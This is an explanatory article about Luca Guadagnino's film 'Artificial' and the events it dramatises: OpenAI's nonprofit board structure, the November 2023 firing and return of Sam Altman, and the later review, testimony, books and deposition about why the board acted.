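# "Artificial", Luca Guadagnino's film about Sam Altman and OpenAI

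## The film, the company and the people portrayed

*Artificial* is a biographical comedy-drama about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Andrew Garfield plays Altman. The Italian director Luca Guadagnino, known for *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*, made the film from a screenplay by the American humorist Simon Rich. The story builds towards November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within five days. The film had its world premiere at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026, though some accounts place the premiere in London, where the London Film Festival gave it a gala screening on 11 October.

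The wording of the London programme may have contributed to the mistake. The British Film Institute, which runs the festival, billed the gala at the Royal Festival Hall as the "International Premiere" (BFI, 2026), a trade term for a first showing outside a film's home country. The New York Film Festival had already announced the world premiere for Alice Tully Hall, in an announcement carried by VIMooZ's *New York Film Festival Adds World Premieres of Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’* (2026). Sky TG24's *Artificial di Luca Guadagnino conquista la critica al debutto a NY* (2026) covered that showing on 6 October, and The Upcoming's *London Film Festival 2026* (2026), a review from the day of the gala, also places the world premiere in New York.

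The film runs 140 minutes and is in English. Damon Albarn, the singer of the British band Blur, wrote the score and original songs, and Malik Hassan Sayeed was the cinematographer. The budget was about $40 million. BFI lists the United States and Italy as the producing countries, while Screen Daily (2026) adds the United Kingdom in its list of the London galas.

Screen Daily reported that Neon, an American independent distributor, bought the worldwide rights in late June 2026 after Amazon MGM Studios, which had commissioned the film, dropped it. Neon will open *Artificial* in American cinemas on 25 December 2026. Flickering Myth's *Andrew Garfield is OpenAI’s Sam Altman in trailer for Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial* (2026) gave the same date when Neon released a second trailer. The film opens in Britain and Ireland on 22 January 2027, according to The Movie Waffler's *First Trailer for Luca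 Guadagnino’s ARTIFICIAL, Starring Andrew Garfield* (2026). Dark Horizons' *First Trailer* describes the Christmas opening as an "awards-qualifying run". Such runs often begin in a small number of cinemas, so many Americans may also have to wait until January.

### OpenAI and its nonprofit board

Eleven people, including Altman and Elon Musk, founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a charity for AI research. Their aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a slightly more demanding definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and states the organisation's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The founders thought AGI could do enormous good or damage, and they wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone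 above its own interest. A charity suited that promise because it has no owners to enrich.

As a charity, OpenAI struggled to raise money. Musk, Altman and other backers pledged $1 billion, but it had received only $133 million by 2021, according to its tax filings. Computing power was expensive, and OpenAI needed more of it every year. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its running costs. DeepMind, a rival laboratory owned by Google, spent $442 million in total that year. In the summer of 2018 OpenAI had to rent 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips from Google for several weeks to train software that played one video game.

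In 2019 the charity, OpenAI, Inc., set up a business in which investors and employees could hold stakes. They could take profits of up to 100 times the sum invested, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. The charity controlled the business through a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, so the charity's board governed the whole enterprise, including its commercial products and its chief executive.

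Microsoft was by far the largest investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion by the end of 2022, and in January 2023 it announced a further $10 billion over several years. In return it received a non-voting minority stake, but it had no seat on the board. Most of the charity's directors could not hold a financial stake in the business, and any director who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

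The directors also decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. This was a matter of judgement, since neither definition comes with a test. Microsoft, the company's biggest backer, had a licence that covered only technology short of AGI, so in principle a vote of the nonprofit board could have denied it access to OpenAI's most valuable product.

### Six directors, four votes

In November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI and three came from outside.

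| Director | Position in November 2023 | Voted to remove Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University | Yes |

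The six-member board decided by majority, so four votes were enough. In an ordinary company, a chief executive in trouble can appeal to the shareholders, who elect the board and can replace it. The charity had no shareholders, its directors chose their own successors, and no investor, including Microsoft, could formally overrule them.

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so removing Altman would have taken five votes. The investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd all left in the first seven months of the year, and nobody replaced them. The three remaining outside directors then needed only one of the three insiders for a majority. Altman was unlikely to vote against himself and Brockman was his close ally, so they needed Sutskever. If he had sided with Altman and Brockman, the vote would have been tied at three and Altman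 would have stayed. This partly explains why a film about Altman gives so much attention to a scientist most of its audience will never have heard of.

OpenAI changed this structure in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and the charity was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation then held 26 per cent of the company. It still appoints the company's directors and can remove them, though by April 2026 all but one of its own directors also sat on the company's board. Microsoft and OpenAI first agreed to leave any declaration of AGI to an independent panel, then in April 2026 dropped the clause that had made such a declaration so consequential for Microsoft.

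### The people and the actors

**Sam Altman (Andrew Garfield)** ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in early-stage companies, before he became OpenAI's full-time chief executive in 2019. He still runs OpenAI, although Sky TG24 calls him its former president. Garfield also played Mark Zuckerberg's discarded partner in *The Social Network*, but his character in *Artificial* is much less of a victim. In The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026), the critic Monica Castillo describes him as an enthusiastic hiker and "hypeman" who pushes the company to grow at the expense of its ideals.

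**Ilya Sutskever (Yura Borisov)** was born in the Soviet Union and studied in Toronto, where he worked on neural networks. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In 2012 he helped build a network that beat every rival at recognising objects in photographs, which persuaded much of the field to adopt the method. He went to Google, left to co-found OpenAI, and left OpenAI in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. VIMooZ names Borisov, known to many viewers from *Anora*, as one of the two leads alongside Garfield. Castillo considers him the heart of the film.

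**Geoffrey Hinton (Mark Rylance)** taught Sutskever at the University of Toronto. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He never worked at OpenAI. According to The A.V. Club, he appears in the film as Sutskever's professor and later his boss at Google, and restrains Sutskever's ambition out of concern for safety.

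**Mira Murati (Monica Barbaro)** was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and the board made her interim chief executive when it dismissed Altman. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, so Esquire Singapore's *Why a Movie About OpenAI’s Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* correctly describes her as the former chief technology officer.

**Greg Brockman (Cooper Hoffman)** helped found OpenAI, which at first operated out of his living room, and recruited many of its first researchers. He was chairman of the board when it removed his ally Altman without his vote. He remains OpenAI's president.

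**Elon Musk (Ike Barinholtz)**, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI with Altman from its founding until he resigned in 2018. He later set up a competing AI company and sued Altman and OpenAI over its turn towards profit. He lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late. Castillo's review describes the film's Musk as a sceptical partner in Altman's effort to win Sutskever away from Google.

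**Dario Amodei (Will Angus)** led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020. He then left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is now OpenAI's closest competitor. He is Anthropic's chief executive.

The roles of four other well-known cast members are less clear. Both festivals announced Jason Schwartzman without naming his role. Dark Horizons identifies the parts played by Garfield, Borisov and Barinholtz, but lists Schwartzman, Zosia Mamet, Billie Lourd and Cooper Koch without roles. Esquire Singapore says only that Schwartzman, Mamet and Lourd have "key roles". None of these cast lists names an actor for any of the three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, although they are obvious people for the film to portray.

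### A film not yet in general release

As of early December 2026, *Artificial* has not yet opened in cinemas. Only festival audiences, critics and the distributors who considered buying it in June have seen it. Everyone else depends on reviews, trailers, interviews and publicity, which are not equally reliable.

Sources disagree about the period the film covers. Esquire Singapore sets the story in November 2023, and Screen Daily, writing before the premiere, also says it chronicles Altman's firing and rehiring. The New York festival's synopsis, as VIMooZ printed it, begins in 2003, with Sutskever taking up neural networks under Hinton. Castillo, who had seen the film, says it follows Sutskever from Hinton's supervision through Google to the founding of OpenAI. Her account and the synopsis are more reliable here, and the cast list supports them. Musk, Hinton and Amodei held no position at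 OpenAI in November 2023, so a film confined to the five days of the firing and rehiring would have had little for them to do.

Festival notices have a different weakness, since they are written to sell tickets. The BFI says Garfield "has rarely been better", and New York's artistic director, Dennis Lim, calls *Artificial* the movie for its moment, but neither is disinterested. Trailers are reliable about how the actors look and sound but much less so about the plot, because editors cut them from scattered scenes and sometimes use material that isn't in the finished film. Critics are the best sources available, but they choose what to describe and hold back endings, so the film may contain scenes that no review mentions.

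This matters more for *Artificial* than for an invented story. A biographical drama is a scripted film about real people, and its writer may make up dialogue, merge several people into one character or compress months into an afternoon. A line that a critic quotes from Garfield's Altman is evidence of what Rich wrote, but whether the real Altman said it has to be established from testimony, documents and reporting about the events themselves.

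## The firing and return of Sam Altman, 17 to 22 November 2023

### Friday: a video call at noon

Sutskever texted Altman on the evening of Thursday 16 November 2023 and asked to talk at noon the next day. When Altman joined the video call on Friday, every director was there except Brockman, the chairman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. This account comes from Brockman, who was not on the call but posted it on X that night. Altman reposted it, according to Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023), so it is effectively Altman's version of the conversation.

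Within half an hour, Brockman learned that the board was removing him as a director, though it considered him "vital to the company" and wanted him to keep his job as president. Sutskever had texted him at 12:19 p.m. (all times are Pacific) to ask for a quick call, and sent a link at 12:23. OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. Murati had known about the firing since the night before. Microsoft learned of it one minute before the public did, and other investors found out from social media, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023).

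OpenAI (2023) announced the firing under the mild title "OpenAI announces leadership transition". The third paragraph stated that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. The next sentence was "The board no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI." Companies usually thank a departing chief executive and describe the departure in mild terms. OpenAI's directors thanked Altman, but they also publicly accused him of something close to lying, without giving an example. By 1 p.m. The Information, a technology news site, had the headline "OpenAI Ousts Sam Altman for Misleading Board".

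Murati immediately became interim chief executive, while the board began looking for a permanent one. The directors wrote that Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman" and report to the new chief executive. He resigned a few hours later in a message that O'Brien (2023) quoted for the Associated Press: "Based on today's news, i quit." Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned that day.

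Sutskever had to defend the decision to the staff that afternoon. At least two employees asked him whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript described in The Information's *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* (2023). He denied it and said the purpose was "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". The journalist Casey Newton, who quoted that remark in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, dates the meeting to Saturday, but The Information was already reporting preparations for it at 1:42 p.m. on Friday. Altman posted that the day had been like "reading your own eulogy while you're still alive".

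### The weekend: talks, a guest badge and a third chief executive

On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo meant to calm them. He attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" and ruled out malfeasance or any cause in the company's finances, business, safety or security practices. This made the firing harder to defend, because a communication problem alone looked like a poor reason to dismiss the best-known chief executive in the industry, and the directors offered nothing more specific.

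Investors were by then organising against the board. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) logged the weekend's reports, most of which relied on unnamed sources. Forbes reported a plan for investors to join with Microsoft, threaten lawsuits and withhold computing power. The New York Times reported that Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new AI company. According to The Verge, the board agreed in principle to resign and restore Altman, then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. deadline to prevent a mass resignation. No mass resignation followed, and late that night Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff he was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would return.

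Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday as a visitor. He posted a photograph of himself holding a guest badge, captioned "First and last time I ever wear one of these." Murati and other executives were pressing the directors to take him back and then resign. The board had appointed Murati interim chief executive two days earlier, and Fortune (2023) reported that she was planning to rehire Altman and Greg Brockman. The main obstacle to Altman's return was the directors' future. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was already in line for a seat on a replacement board.

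The directors looked for another chief executive instead. Nat Friedman, who had run the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, the head of Scale AI, reportedly turned the job down. Dario Amodei declined to discuss a deal that might have merged OpenAI with Anthropic. The board then found Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch who had argued publicly for slowing the development of advanced AI. He would be OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023).

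Sutskever told the staff on Sunday night that Shear was taking over and Altman was not coming back. All four directors signed a memo calling the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They said Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had left them unable to supervise the company, but again cited no specific incident.

Just before midnight, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023) gives the time of the post as shortly before 3 a.m. on Monday in New York. In the same announcement, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), Nadella said Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and that he looked forward to getting to know Shear.

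Shear introduced himself in a post at 1:01 a.m. on Monday. He promised to hire an independent investigator and produce a full report within 30 days, to listen to staff and customers, and to rebuild the management team. He would also push for "significant governance changes" if the findings justified them. Although the board had chosen him as leader, he said it had handled Altman's removal "very badly".

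### Monday: 747 signatures

Before 7 a.m. on Monday, The Information was reporting that OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit unless the board resigned. In a letter, the signatories told the directors that "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that firing Altman and removing Brockman from the board had damaged the mission and the company. They said they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. They also objected to Shear's appointment. According to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, executives had worked with the board "around the clock" on a solution, but the directors replaced Murati within two days of the firing.

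Early reports on Monday put the number of signatures at more than 500, and by mid-afternoon over 95 per cent of the staff had signed. By the end of the day the total was 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

By Monday morning Sutskever had signed the employee letter, and his signature mattered more than any other. He had told Altman of the firing on Friday and signed the board's defence of it on Sunday night. The Financial Times reported that staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he posted, in a message that Black Enterprise reproduced. He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it, but he did not say he would leave the board.

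Sutskever's change of mind did not give Altman a majority. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner no longer needed his vote. The three held firm on Monday and were ready to find out how many employees would really leave, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations.

Before the dispute was settled, Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who sent him their CVs. The AI companies Anthropic and Cohere received more enquiries from OpenAI customers looking for another supplier. The investor Vinod Khosla called on Shear, who had been in the job for less than a day, to quit. Late in the evening Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, told staff that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume on Tuesday, "when everyone's had a little more sleep".

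### Tuesday night: the return

The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, with a new initial board made up of Taylor as chairman, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Microsoft welcomed the news on its page of statements at 10:15 p.m., when it was already Wednesday in New York, which is why some accounts date the return to 21 November and others to 22 November. Altman had been out for about 106 hours.

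Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, but the directors won some concessions. D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing, stayed on the board, although the employee letter had called for all the directors to resign. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events.

In a post that Fortune quoted, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased" with the result after "~72 very intense hours of work". That figure was too high, since he had taken the board's call on Sunday and held the title for about two days. Altman later thanked him for a "key and constructive role" in the settlement.

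Altman's return became formal a week later, on 29 November, when he and Taylor sent messages to the company. Murati became chief technology officer again, Brockman and the three researchers returned, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that the two were discussing how Sutskever could continue at OpenAI. He also claimed that the company had lost no employees.

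### How a board with the votes lost

The nonprofit board had the legal power to choose the chief executive and used it three times in five days, appointing Murati, then Shear and finally Altman. Nobody overruled the board, and no court intervened. But the directors had very little power beyond choosing the chief executive, and they could not make 770 employees come to work.

An AI company is unusually vulnerable when its staff threaten to quit. OpenAI owned its trained models, its software and the ChatGPT name, but it needed its researchers and engineers to run those products and build the next ones. A factory owner can hire new workers for the same machines, but few people anywhere could have replaced OpenAI's researchers, and several of the companies that employed such people were trying to hire OpenAI's staff that Monday.

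Microsoft's offer gave resentful employees a credible way to leave together for a company with money, computing power and the chief executive they wanted. Without it, each would have had to look for a job separately, and many might have stayed to see what their colleagues did. Microsoft had also told its customers on the first day that its long-term agreement gave it "full access to everything we need" from OpenAI, so it could carry on with its products while it took in the staff. Nadella told interviewers on Monday that he would support Altman whether Altman went back to OpenAI or worked at Microsoft.

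Investors controlled OpenAI's next round of funding and could withhold it without going to court. ChatGPT was famous but not close to profitable, and one former employee described OpenAI to Newton as "a money incinerator". The investors' legal threats probably gave them less leverage, because the charity's directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors' returns, and a lawsuit would have taken far longer than five days.

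The three directors could still have refused to settle. They would then have kept control of an organisation with perhaps a few dozen employees, while most of its former staff did much the same work at Microsoft, beyond the charity's reach. For anyone who had fired Altman to keep AGI under a charity's control, that would have been worse than his return. However, the staff never had to carry out their threat, so it is unknown how many of the 747 who signed would have left, and people sign more readily when they expect the signature to be enough.

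### The $86 billion share sale

Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so staff paid partly in equity could seldom sell it. In November 2023 they were weeks away from a chance to do so, in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital, a New York investment firm. Investors would buy existing equity from staff at a set price, and OpenAI would receive none of the money.

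The price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its $28 billion valuation in April 2023, according to HRKatha. Investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If the 770 employees had been the only sellers and had sold equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. That average is only a rough guide, because former employees and other shareholders could also sell, and some people held much more stock than others.

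The firing put OpenAI's share sale in doubt. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (The Information, 2023) reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. By that night, with staff working to bring Altman and Brockman back, the deal looked safe again. After the return, a person familiar with the deal told The Information that it was back on track at the same $86 billion valuation, and employees got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell.

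Staff had reasons besides money to sign the letter. Many admired Altman, most had learned of the firing from a public announcement, and the directors would not explain themselves. But the share sale gave even employees with no opinion of Altman a reason to want him back quickly. Anyone who carried out the threat to leave would have helped destroy the value of their own shares, so signatories who wanted to sell had reason to hope that the board would give in before anyone had to resign.

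### What people thought the reason was

The board's silence left room for other people's explanations. Four were in circulation by the end of the week.

The board itself gave Altman's lack of **honesty** as its reason, in Friday's announcement and again in Sunday's memo. In Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023), a person familiar with the directors' thinking said that no single incident had led to the firing, and that the majority had gradually come to feel they could not rely on what Altman told them. The directors had expected an outside campaign against the decision but not near-unanimous opposition from the staff. Without examples, outsiders could not judge the charge. Few people knew that week of the Sutskever memo, which Sutskever had prepared for the independent directors about Altman's conduct.

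The **safety** explanation came mainly from employees and anonymous sources. The Information reported on Friday evening that staff had been arguing before the firing over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, and Sutskever's remark about AGI that benefits humanity encouraged the idea that safety was the cause. Lightcap and Shear both denied it. Lightcap was not a director and knew only what the board had told him. Shear's denial is stronger evidence, because he asked about the reasons before he took the job and, as a supporter of slower development, would have had little cause to hide a dispute over safety. But he denied only a "specific disagreement on safety". According to Axios's source, the directors saw safe development as their main responsibility and felt unable to meet it if they could not trust the chief executive's account of the company. Both sides could therefore be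 right, since distrust could be a safety problem without any quarrel over a particular product.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as relayed by Fortune, pointed to **commercial speed**. They said Altman and Sutskever disagreed over how fast to turn research into products, and that the dispute came to a head at OpenAI's first developer conference on 6 November. Altman launched GPTs there, which are chatbots that customers could adapt. Newton saw these as a first step towards AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and wrote that the release of GPTs had reportedly infuriated Sutskever. He also pointed to Altman's outside projects, including a proposed AI chip company, which might speed up the technology OpenAI existed to handle with care. Shear's post also counts against a simple version of this theory, because he wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support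 for "commercializing our awesome models".

**A secret research breakthrough** was the last of the four explanations to appear and had the least evidence. Altman had already won his job back when Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the directors about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. After Reuters asked about it, OpenAI acknowledged to its staff that it had a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reportedly solve basic mathematical problems. This did not confirm that the project played a part in the firing. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who described the letter as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances, according to the extract published by OODA Loop. Two days before the Reuters report, Axios's source had said that no massive recent leap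 in AI had prompted the decision.

A week after Altman's return, his alleged lack of candour was still the only reason the board had given publicly for firing him. Semafor reported that this unsettled some employees, and that a number had begun looking for jobs at competitors even after they knew he was coming back. The new board had promised an independent review, and on 8 December Taylor announced that Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of the law firm WilmerHale would conduct it.

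## What testimony, inquiries and reporting have added since 2023

### The WilmerHale review, March 2024

OpenAI announced the result of the WilmerHale review on 8 March 2024, three months after the work began. Taylor had told staff after Altman's return that he and Summers would form the committee overseeing it. WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long.

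WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about the safety or security of products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but in a hurry, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

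That phrase is weaker than a finding that the dismissal was unjustified, which WilmerHale did not make. A board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. WilmerHale accepted that the announcement of 17 November gave the board's real reasons, so the directors meant what they wrote about Altman's candour. But OpenAI published no finding on whether he had misled them.

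Taylor was kinder to the old board when he spoke to reporters on a Zoom call, telling them the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith" (OODA Loop, 2024). The published summary does not include those words.

The evidence stayed private, and OpenAI gave no examples of the conduct that had made the directors lose trust in Altman. OODA Loop's account mentions a report that the lawyers submitted, but The New Yorker wrote in April 2026 that no written report had come out, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the incoming directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed that. It is unclear whether a full written report exists.

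Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the settlement that restored Altman, so they had an obvious interest in ending the matter quietly, though that does not make the review a whitewash. Sutskever, who had led the case against Altman, later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The lawyers had interviewed him, but he said he was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

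The board declared its "full confidence" in Altman and gave him back his seat, according to AP News' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). It also added three directors from outside the company and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, thought this looked like an attempt to close the affair. Altman apologised for how he had treated a former director he believed was harming OpenAI, saying he wished he had shown "more grace and care". Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable.

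### Toner's account, May 2024

Toner gave the first detailed public account by any of the directors in May 2024. She and McCauley published an essay in The Economist, and two days later she appeared on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims and had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection but declined to go through it line by line.

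| Toner's charge | Reply |
|---|---|
| The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter | Taylor and Summers: ChatGPT was a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months |
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies | OpenAI: the fund was in his name temporarily, so that it could start quickly, and he had no financial interest in it |
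| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes | Taylor: the review found that product safety was not the reason for the firing |
| After Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board | Altman apologised for his handling of a former director, without admitting a lie |
| Two executives described "psychological abuse" by Altman and gave the board screenshots | Taylor: the review was extensive, and over 95 per cent of staff had asked for Altman's return |

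Several of these replies do not answer the accusations. Taylor and Summers explained why the ChatGPT launch might have seemed too minor to report, but they did not claim that Altman had reported it. The finding about product safety concerns the directors' motive, not the accuracy of what Altman told them about safety procedures. The reply about the fund is better because it offers an innocent explanation that investigators could check, and OpenAI had already moved the fund out of Altman's control by then.

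Altman confirmed in court in 2026 that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Toner had less basis for what she said about Altman's departure from Y Combinator. She repeated a claim that the firm had fired him, which its co-founder Paul Graham publicly denied. Graham said the firm told Altman it would need another president if he was going to work full-time at OpenAI, and Altman agreed to leave. Unlike Toner, Graham was involved in those events, but he is also an old friend and admirer of Altman.

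### Two books and an extract, spring 2025

Two journalists published books in May 2025 that reconstructed the weeks before the firing. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal interviewed Altman for *The Optimist*, her biography of him. OpenAI did not cooperate with Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a more hostile history of the company. Altman posted that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", and named Hagey's as one of only two in which he and the company had participated.

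Hagey's main addition was a set of specific incidents. In an extract the Journal ran on 28 March 2025, she reported that Altman had told the board a safety panel had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but that Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In Hagey's account of the dispute over Toner's paper, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board. When McCauley heard this, she knew she had said nothing of the kind.

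Hao put more weight on fear about where Altman was leading the company. She quoted Sutskever as telling directors that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI", and reported that Murati had expressed similar unease. Both writers presented Sutskever and Murati as the main sources of the evidence against Altman, tracing the firing to two of the company's most senior insiders rather than to the three outside directors, whom many employees had blamed in 2023.

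Both books relied heavily on anonymous sources, so neither was enough to establish much on its own. But Sutskever soon answered questions under oath about Hagey's extract.

### Sutskever's deposition, October 2025

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, in a pretrial deposition for the suit against OpenAI. They asked mainly about the Sutskever memo. The court released parts of the deposition, which a reader typed out and posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

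Sutskever's memo about Altman ran to 52 pages. The New Yorker later described a dossier of about 70 pages, which may include a second memo, critical of Brockman, that Sutskever also sent to the board. He sent the Altman memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in an email set to disappear, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions "disappear". Sutskever wanted the three directors to dismiss Altman. He had already been talking to them about Altman when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

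On the first page Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. The later sections contained particular cases:

- **A safety review.** Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly.
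- **Research leadership.** Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, one of the researchers who would resign over the firing, conflicting things about how the company would be run.
- **Dario Amodei's demands.** Before he left to found Anthropic, Amodei had wanted to run all research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor refusing.
- **Retaliation.** One section accused Altman of subtly punishing Murati for the criticism she had given him.
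- **Y Combinator.** Sutskever wrote that the firm had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, the claim that Graham had denied in 2024.

These cases vary widely in seriousness. A false statement about a safety review could have put an unchecked product on sale. Indecision over Amodei's demands was at worst poor management, and it happened about three years before the firing. Sutskever now thinks the demands were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

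Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots and much of the information in what Sutskever wrote around them. The screenshots included texts between Altman and Brockman and her own written review of Altman. Murati told Sutskever the Y Combinator story, which she had heard from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not ask Kwon about the safety review, or Brockman about a claim that Brockman's previous employer, the payments company Stripe, had in effect fired him. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked why not, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

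Eddy's questions were in effect OpenAI's reply to the memo, and they weakened it somewhat. Sutskever admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had thought he knew in 2023. He now considered second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". But he also said he had learned no facts since 2023 that changed his view, so his concession was about the quality of the proof, and he did not withdraw the accusation. A screenshot of Altman's messages is also direct evidence of what Altman wrote, whoever supplied it.

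Eddy read Sutskever two passages from Hagey's extract. He confirmed the one that said he had been waiting for the board to change before trying to replace Altman. He needed a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 produced one. He denied the other, which said he had expected the employees to cheer. He had thought they would not "feel strongly either way", which was still a bad misjudgement of people he had worked with for years.

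#### The call with Anthropic

Sutskever also described talks about a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing. Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the proposal was dropped very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger, but remembered the other directors as much more favourable, especially Toner.

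According to 2023 reports, Amodei simply declined to discuss a deal. Sutskever was on the call, but he was recalling it almost two years later and was unsure of the day. The two accounts match on the result but differ on how interested Anthropic was.

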